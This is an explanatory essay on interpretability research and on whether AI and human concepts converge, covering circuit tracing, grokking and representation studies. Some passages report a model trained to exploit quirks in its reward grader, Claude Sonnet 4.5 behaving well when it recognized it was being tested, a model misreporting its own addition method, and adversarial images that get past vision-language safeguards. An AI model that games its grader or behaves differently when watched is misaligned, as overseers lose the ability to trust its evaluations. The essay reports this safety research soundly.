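The first sign of this was that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. That suggested circles but didn't show that the network used them to add, so the researchers looked at the weights that turn the neurons' activity into scores for the answers. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity.

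Then they replaced parts of the network with their own formulas. When they did this to the 433 neurons, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. This suggests that what their account left out was mostly noise, since removing something important would have made the network worse.

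The account also explained a sudden improvement during training. The network soon got every training sum right, but did badly on new sums until it had been through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on new sums then rose sharply to nearly 100%, an effect researchers call grokking. Because Nanda's team knew which frequencies to look for, they could measure how much of the rotation procedure was present at each stage. The procedure had been forming since about the 1,400th pass, but accuracy on new sums barely changed for thousands of passes and jumped only as training removed the answers the network had memorized.

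The procedure is alien in that few people would think of using trigonometry to add 5 and 4, yet anyone who remembers some school mathematics can follow it and check it. This is the best evidence that people can understand a procedure nobody would have chosen. But the team spent a lot of effort on a tiny network with one task, and they already had the mathematics of waves and circles needed to describe it.

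### The clock and the pizza

Other networks add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. The standard transformer learned the rotation procedure, which they call the Clock. The other, whose attention they held constant, learned a procedure they call the Pizza.

Both networks place the numbers around circles. The Clock network then uses attention to multiply coordinates, as in the identities above. The Pizza network averages the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint between 11 and 1 lies on the vertical line through the centre. So do the midpoints between 10 and 2, 8 and 4, and 7 and 5, and all these pairs add up to 12. Pairs that add up to 1, such as 11 and 2, have their midpoints on a slightly tilted line. These lines cut the circle into slices, and to find the answer, the network only has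 to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and a pair of ordinary units can compute an absolute value.

The Pizza fails when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 8 and 2, so the network can't distinguish a sum of 12 from a sum of 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one is closer together on another. When the researchers restricted it to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got every sum right.

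The researchers used the same weakness to identify the procedure. Unlike a Clock network, a Pizza network should give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite. When they isolated each circle in turn, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Changing a network's width or how strongly it used attention could make it switch abruptly from one procedure to the other. Some networks learned neither, or ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side.

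Both networks had learned the same task, and nobody could have told from the task alone which procedure each one used. So a researcher who has reconstructed one network's procedure can't assume that the next network will work the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different procedures. This doesn't have to conflict with the findings of Zhong and colleagues, because two procedures can be the same in outline and differ in their details. An engineer who wants to know which sums a network will get wrong needs those details.

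*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found circles in a diffusion model, a very different kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise. The model learned modular addition with images in place of numbers, and it too turned its inputs into waves and combined them with trigonometric identities.

### A procedure that looked like a mess

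Networks could also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but when researchers analysed them in the same way as the addition networks, they found every frequency in use at once. These networks seemed to use a different procedure that was harder to interpret.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the analysis. An old method turns multiplication into addition. Starting from exponent 0, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so every number except 0 has an exponent, called its discrete logarithm. The exponent of 5 is 5, and the exponent of 4 is 4. To multiply 5 by 4, we add their exponents to get 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. The third power of 3 is 27, which is 6 modulo 7. This matches 5 times 4, since 20 is 6 more than 14.

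Sorting the numbers by exponent instead of by size revealed a few clear frequencies, and the neurons fell into groups with one frequency each. The network was multiplying by adding exponents. It had been hard to read because people had described it with a concept that suited addition rather than multiplication. A failure to find order in a network is therefore weak evidence that there is none, because people may not yet have looked for the right kind.

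### Proof as a measure of understanding

In all these studies, the researchers had to judge for themselves when an explanation was good enough. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input.

The networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Testing every input on 151 trained networks gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. This took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations per network and required no understanding of how the networks worked.

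The researchers found a simple procedure in the weights. Each network has one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the list contains 50 and 49, most of the attention goes to 50. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output.

This knowledge let them skip most of the checking. For instance, they proved that if a network is right about certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about related lists with four. This cut the work to about $2^{25}$ operations, a four-millionth of the original amount, and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation needed only about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guaranteed just 70.2%.

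The guarantee drops because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If the researchers treat some small component as noise, the proof must allow for that noise always pushing towards a wrong answer. A better explanation leaves less out, which can raise the guarantee. The 70.2% proof relies on some components hardly changing with certain inputs, and without that step it would have guaranteed only 34.9%.

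The 70.2% figure doesn't measure how much of the network the researchers understood. They knew how its main procedure worked but couldn't explain why its many small errors don't build up. When they simplified several tables of weights separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, people could understand what a network does and still be unable to guarantee that it will do it.

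*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can grade any mechanistic explanation, wherever it came from, for accuracy and simplicity. That would be very useful in a field where researchers argue so much about standards. So far, though, Gross's team has shown it working only on a toy task, in one-layer networks that have attention but none of the usual neurons.

### Tracing a circuit through a large model

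A commercial language model is far too large to take apart by hand. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method for reconstructing how a model produced one token in response to one prompt. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.

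They begin by training a substitute for the model's neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes the model's activity with a few features from a large dictionary. But a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas this substitute predicts what a layer of neurons will output, so its features can replace the neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The model with these features in place of its neurons is called the replacement model. In a test on a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for half of a varied set of prompts.

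That isn't close enough to learn much about the original, so the researchers adjust the replacement for the prompt they want to study. They add error terms to make up the difference between its results and the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The outputs now match exactly, but only because of these corrections, which nobody can interpret.

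Next they draw the graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edges are the effects of one node on another. If a feature $s$ has strength $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that connects it to a feature $t$, then its effect is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for Texas has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature for saying "Austin", so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. Another feature, for naming a capital, has a strength of 3 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 3. If nothing else contributes, the Texas feature supplies two-fifths of the total.

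Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain. The researchers read examples of what activates each feature, then group related features by hand and label each group.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model and the two might work differently. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They settle the labels before measuring the results. Even when the test succeeds, the graph can show which information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended there, because the attention patterns are fixed.

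### Capitals and rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one experiment, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have identified the state first, or it could have used a direct link between Dallas and Austin learned from its training text.

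The graph showed both a two-step path and a direct one. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", while another connection ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced that answer, so the model must have used the intermediate step.

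The researchers were more surprised to find that the model sometimes planned its rhymes. Since a language model produces one token at a time, they had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and they steered the second line towards a comparison that could end with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit". They also inserted features for a chosen word into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their dictionary lacked features for some of the words.

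### How the model adds 36 and 59

The builders of a language model can't tell from its correct answers which method of addition it has learned, but Lindsey's team was able to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and examine how it adds two-digit numbers.

The model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path uses features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. So the model has memorized sums only for single digits, and it gets the rest from an estimate.

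When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They found no sign of these steps in the graph. During training, the model had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had learned a different method for doing the addition. People also give wrong accounts of how they think, but here the researchers could compare the model's account with its mechanism.

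The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in text that is not obviously arithmetic, including a list of academic references. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995. To predict the year in a reference to that volume, the model in effect added 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This shows that the feature performs the same addition in different settings, which is much stronger evidence for its label than a set of similar sums would be.

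Tracing can also separate two causes of the same behaviour. The team studied a version of the model that had been deliberately trained to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit known quirks in the automated system that graded its answers. One quirk was that the grader favoured recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The team expected features for the grader's quirks to be responsible. These features did contribute, since suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables", but stronger paths ran to "chocolate" directly from ordinary cooking features. The model had apparently also learned to mention chocolate whenever the subject was food.

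### The other three-quarters

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that the successful cases they chose to publish are a biased sample. Even in these cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their most consistent finding was that the model's computation is complicated even on quite simple prompts. Almost every graph contained several mechanisms running in parallel, some reinforcing one another and some competing.

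The quarter is the researchers' own impression, and different prompts would give a different figure. The result is still remarkable, because people had no way to trace such a model a few years earlier. When the method works, an experienced researcher can see the main mechanism in under ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two. But an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a graph has learned very little, because the suspicious part could be in the error terms or the attention patterns. The researchers think there is a very significant chance that the method would miss a computation that mattered for safety.

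Models have also advanced since that study, while some of the clearest circuit work has used very small networks, like the one that multiplies by adding exponents, or specially trained sparse models that are too expensive to build at full size. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

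### The turn to partial understanding

By the end of 2025, Nanda no longer aimed to reverse-engineer leading models as completely as he had the network that learned modular addition. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that his team had moved away from that goal over the past year. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and solve them with whatever methods worked, trying the simplest first.

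They gave several technical reasons. Methods based on dictionaries of features leave substantial errors that show no sign of going away. Networks also repair themselves, so when a researcher switches off one part, other parts may take over its work. The output may then hardly change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the part did nothing. Leading models also now write long chains of thought and use tools over many steps, choosing tokens partly by chance. An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, while a model working on a large program may write many thousands.

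The team also thought they had been measuring the wrong thing. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged their progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations from a few features. The reconstructions improved, but nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered. The team learned far more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where simpler methods did better. They now want every project to include a "proxy task", a test on today's models that shows whether the researchers are getting closer to their real goal.

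Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it did. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted that direction, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and nobody had to work out the circuit behind the behaviour.

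This method controls the model with very little knowledge of the mechanism, and it solved an urgent problem. But the 8% is informative only if the change removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested and did nothing else. If it also made the model generally more careless, some of the bad behaviour would be a side effect. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling this out is a core difficulty. Someone who knew the circuit would have a much better chance of ruling it out.

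*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher who works on sparse circuits, defends the older goal. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really going on, and that researchers are still making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. In the Alignment Forum replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, another critic objected to choosing research by its expected impact within ten years. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Someone else answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps.

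Nanda's team considers the ambitious approach one bet among several and doesn't rule out that it could succeed with more time and money. They ask only that people judge it by what it achieves on real tasks. The reconstruction of OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit passed a small version of this test, because it let researchers predict which lists would make the model fail.

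## Do learned systems and people form the same concepts?

Nanda's team could make sense of the network that added by rotation because people already knew about circles and waves. People also already have the concept of a state, which let Lindsey's team trace Claude's reasoning from Dallas to Austin. Whether researchers can keep interpreting networks this way depends partly on whether the networks form roughly the same concepts as people do.

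One argument that learned systems and people will form the same concepts is that they deal with the same world, and neither can keep track of all of it. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but not how each hair is moving. A robot trying not to step on the cat needs the same summary. Today's systems also learn largely from text people wrote and photographs people took.

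### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed this argument into the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that discards most of the detail about something and keeps what helps to predict other things. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) breaks the hypothesis into separate claims. One is that most learners draw their summaries from the same fairly small set. Another is that the summaries are distinct, so a learner might track a gear's speed or its temperature but not an arbitrary mixture of the two. A third is that any general-purpose learner can acquire any of these summaries, much as someone who has never seen snow gets the idea after a few examples. If the hypothesis is right, a future AI's concepts should not be "fundamentally alien" to people, although it might track things in more detail than people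 can.

Wentworth's main reason is that most detail doesn't travel far. The exact motion of one atom in a gear makes no difference to someone across the room, but the gear's speed might. One of his results, the telephone theorem, concerns a chain of variables $X_0, X_1, X_2, \ldots$ in which each depends only on the one before, as in the children's game where players whisper a message down a line. The information $I$ that a player has about the original message can't increase along the line:

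$$I(X_0;X_1) \ge I(X_0;X_2) \ge I(X_0;X_3) \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Since it can't fall below zero either, it must level off, and from then on the players pass along nearly everything that is left. Suppose that every player copies one binary digit of the message perfectly but flips each of the others 10% of the time. After 20 players, the first digit is still correct, while each of the others is correct 50.6% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A listener at the end of the line can rely only on the first digit.

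But the theorem is about information, and Chan, Lang and Jenner, who wrote out a full proof of it, point out that no theorem yet shows that different learners will adopt the same summaries. The proposed definitions also depend on how someone describes a system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of one reveals something about the position of the other. But if a physicist describes the pair by their midpoint and the gap between them, which is just as legitimate, the midpoint may reveal nothing about the gap. Wentworth largely accepted that these theorems are missing. He thinks experiments should settle the hypothesis, but by 2023 nobody in his programme had run a major test of it.

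### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim that is easier to test. It argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

They expect this partly because training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work well for all of them. Larger networks should also be better at finding the best one. And training tends to favour simple solutions, which would make a huge network less likely to develop a needlessly complicated one of its own.

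They support the argument with a calculation for an idealized world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish things that occur close together from things paired at random. At its best, it gives two things $a$ and $b$ representations $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ whose similarity is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

The fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance. It is the same for photographs and text if both record the same events equally fully. Colours come close to meeting this condition. Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from which ones appear together in photographs, and separately from language. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

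For most things, words and pictures don't carry exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues admit that a description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one, and that it's hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. Networks that receive different information can't converge completely, however large they become.

### Comparing neighbours

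To test the hypothesis, researchers can compare which things each of two networks represents as similar. They can't compare activations number by number, because one network might use 768 numbers and the other 4,096, and the twelfth number in one doesn't correspond to the twelfth in the other.

Take five items and ask which of the other four is nearest to each in a vision network, which sees pictures, and in a language model, which reads captions. An invented result might be:

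| Item | Nearest in the vision network | Nearest in the language model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat | No |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Taxi | Bus | Bus | Yes |
| Bus | Taxi | Taxi | Yes |

Dogs look like wolves, but people often write about cats and dogs together. The two networks agree on four items out of five, for a score of 0.8, while random choices would score 0.25 on average. With more items, researchers usually compare the $k$ nearest neighbours of each. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of neighbours of item $i$ in the two networks, the score for $n$ items is

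$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used this measure on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference.

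### What survives a fairer test

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once. The best known, centered kernel alignment (CKA), makes a table of the similarity between every pair of items in each network and measures how well the two tables match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that such scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

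Unrelated networks match to some extent by chance when their representations are wide, with thousands of numbers, and the test has only about a thousand items. Depth also makes chance matches more likely, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 40 layers have 1,600.

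To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. Many shuffles show what scores to expect by chance. If $\tau$ is the score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

With $\tau$ at 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20.

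Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. Better language models were more similar to vision models in which things they represented as close together, but not in how close. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which claims convergence only in these local relationships.

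Even the local agreement may be fairly coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) gave the networks many more options in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The vision model could then pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picked a caption about the same make. For one pair of vision and language models, the agreement score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

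Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than ten out of 1,024, so some fall in the scores was inevitable. But when Koepke and colleagues compared two vision models or two language models in the same way, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. So networks trained on the same kind of data can agree on fine detail. Vision and language models still agreed on the nearest 1% of items, which amounts to agreeing on broad categories. Longer captions helped at first, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

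The dispute over the large-scale arrangement isn't settled either. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked each network's items into a single tree of the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. Better models shared more links, which suggested that convergence goes beyond local neighbourhoods. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links only joined items to their nearest neighbours, so the tree added little new evidence. It also showed that correcting for the choice of the best layer can remove a real trend along with a false one. When it compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with the size of the language model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the measured similarity depends on the test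 items as well as the networks.

### Which is the odd one out?

So far these comparisons have been between networks. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could converge on a distinction that no person makes.

One way to bring people in is to show them three objects and ask which is the odd one out. The choice reveals which two they consider most alike. Researchers have collected about 4.7 million such answers for 1,854 everyday objects. There are more than a billion possible sets of three, so they fit a model that predicts the answers they don't have. It gives each object $i$ a short list of numbers, $x_i$, and assumes that people keep objects $i$ and $j$ together, and reject $k$, with probability

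$$p = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

The products measure similarity. If they are 2, 1 and 0 for the three pairs, people should keep the first pair together about 67% of the time. After fitting, each position in the list usually has a recognizable meaning, such as "animal", "food" or "made of metal".

In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues used the same method on VGG-16, an image network from 2014, deriving its choices from its activations. Many of the network's dimensions looked as easy to interpret as the human ones. A direct comparison showed that the network relied much more on visual properties, such as shape and texture, while people relied more on what the objects were. Someone who had read only the dimensions' labels could have missed this difference.

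Changde Du and colleagues (2025) instead put the question to ChatGPT-3.5, which received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which received pictures. They collected 4.7 million answers from each model and found 66 dimensions for each. Most of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and they helped to predict activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. The likeness to people was strong, but the models relied more on categories and less on appearance than people do, the opposite of VGG-16.

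Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found that vision networks often miss the broader levels of human categories. A network may distinguish breeds of dog very well and still group a lizard with a leaf because both are green. The researchers trained one model to imitate human odd-one-out answers, used it to label a huge number of new image sets, and trained other networks on those labels. These networks then made more human judgments and were better at learning from a few examples and coping with unfamiliar kinds of image. This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable systems, because grouping images more as people do also proved useful to the networks. But ordinary training hadn't led them to do this, so the pressure to form useful summaries is evidently not enough by itself to produce human categories.

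### Features that networks share with brains

If learning from the same world leads every learner to the same concepts, the features that many networks share should also appear in brains, and those peculiar to one network should not. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner tested this in 2025. They took hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with very different designs and measured how well other networks could reproduce each one. They then compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The most widely shared dimensions also matched the brain best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten such dimensions had little effect on its overall resemblance to the brain.

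Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues (2024) selected sentences and pictures that different networks represented in similar ways, and others that the networks represented differently. The networks predicted people's brain responses better for the first group.

These results are the best evidence so far for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because most of these networks were not trained to resemble a brain. Still, fewer than ten dimensions can't hold many concepts. Brain scans average over huge numbers of neurons, so they are much better at showing whether someone is looking at a face than how that person tells two faces apart. The agreement may be coarse, as it was between vision and language models.

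### Patterns that people don't notice

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT showed that networks also learn from things people don't see. They altered each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, until a network assigned it to another category chosen at random. The changes were so slight that a person would hardly notice them. They then relabelled each picture to match the network's answer, so a photograph that plainly showed a dog might now have the label "cat".

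The researchers trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It could not have learned anything about cats from the visible dogs, so it must have learned from the faint alterations. Since this helped it with ordinary photographs, similar faint patterns must occur in real pictures of cats. In a harder version, the researchers gave every category the label of the next one in the list, so a network relying on the visible objects would always be wrong. The new network still got 44% right.

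This matters for the argument from one shared world because the patterns are in the world and help with the task, but people don't use them. A learner with different senses or a different objective can therefore find different useful summaries in the same photographs.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite difference, things that a network treats as the same but people don't. They began with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural picture or recording. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for colours that look identical although physically different. The network still classified a metamer of an elephant picture, for example, as an elephant. People choosing among 16 categories could often recognize metamers made from a network's early layers, but most of those made from late layers looked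 to them like noise or meaningless texture.

Other networks often couldn't recognize the metamers either, so each network has blind spots of its own. This fits the findings about brains, because in both cases what people don't share with a network is peculiar to that network. When a network's metamers were easier for other networks to recognize, they also tended to be easier for people.

### Do newer models still have them?

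Feather and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on much larger collections, including OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. The problem was smaller, but still present, in networks trained on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to cause errors. Their test needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't run it on a closed commercial system.

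Adversarial examples have also outlasted several generations of networks. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that altered pictures could make language models with vision produce text their developers had trained them to avoid. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a network to resist small alterations to CIFAR-10 pictures. It classified 74% of the altered pictures correctly, a record at the time, while ordinary networks get nearly all of the unaltered pictures right. The researchers estimated that people would get about 90% of the altered pictures right, because some alterations changed what the picture appeared to show.

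Subtle image changes that mislead a neural network can also influence people. In a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, people saw two altered copies of a picture and were asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the copy altered to look like a cat to a network more often than chance, even when the alterations were very small. So people are sensitive to at least some of these patterns, but far too weakly to name or rely on them.

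### How much comes from human text and labels?

The models that behaved most like people in the odd-one-out task had learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Such a model can give the human answer because people have already written down that hammers and wrenches are tools. This agreement with people makes the model easier to talk to and interpret, but it is weak evidence that every intelligence would arrive at the concept of a tool.

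Human influence also shows up when researchers compare training methods. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed more with language models than other vision models did, and that the agreement fell after further training on image categories alone. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues had found that a vision network's training data and objective greatly affected how well it matched human similarity judgments, while its size and architecture made almost no difference. This counts against the idea that scale alone produces human concepts. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

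Text and labels can't be the whole explanation, because the arrangement of colours also emerged from photographs without any words. Photographs aren't a neutral sample of the world, since people choose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame, but nobody designed CIFAR-10 to show that orange lies between red and yellow.

AlphaZero is a clearer case because it learned chess without any human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human chess concepts from its activations, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. People and AlphaZero probably share these concepts because the rules make them important. But chess is a narrow domain with exact rules, and being able to read a concept from activations doesn't show that the network uses it.

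In a messier world, systems trained on the same reward may form much more varied concepts. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that have to do many tasks well, and accept that a specialized one might do better with shortcuts "detached from reality". A trading program that received only prices and a score for profit would not need the concept of a company if some pattern in the prices worked just as well. Evidence about systems that learn by acting is also scarce. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored whether networks that predict the effects of actions converge.

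Today's leading models learn many human concepts from text before developers train them with rewards. Rewarding a model for solving difficult problems doesn't directly encourage it to keep those concepts unchanged, but it doesn't encourage it to replace the ones that work either. Researchers could measure how much these concepts change by giving a model the odd-one-out test, and comparing which items have similar activations, before and after this training.

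## Could a learned system use concepts that people lack?

AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, but it plays better than any person. Much of that advantage comes from how fast it calculates, but some may come from concepts that no human player has formed.

A network might use concepts that people lack but could learn, or concepts that no explanation could give them. Oxygen was once a concept of the first kind. Nobody in 1700 had it, but a teacher with the right experiments could have taught it to a chemist of the time. Concepts of the second kind would be beyond people, as prime numbers are beyond a dog.

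### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that appear in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. The researchers treated a concept as a unit of useful knowledge and assumed that the network represents it as a direction in its activations.

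They had no labels to guide them, so they used AlphaZero's own choices. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a search procedure follows the suggestions several moves ahead and settles on one line of play. If AlphaZero clearly prefers that line to another, some difference between the two should appear in the activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those at the same point in a worse one. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ that solves

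$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, so keeping it small favours a direction that relies on few activations. Some further condition must exclude a list of zeros, which would pass trivially. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and they were 3 and 1 in the preferred line but 1 and 2 in the worse one. The direction (1, 0) gives 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the worse one, so it passes. The direction (0, 1) fails because it gives 1 for the preferred line and 2 for the worse one. The real layers have thousands of activations, and the researchers compared each preferred line with several worse ones. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

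The researchers searched only chess positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move. Such positions are more likely to involve something the program learned late in training.

Many of the directions they found were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

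To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the $k$ main patterns in each set of games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

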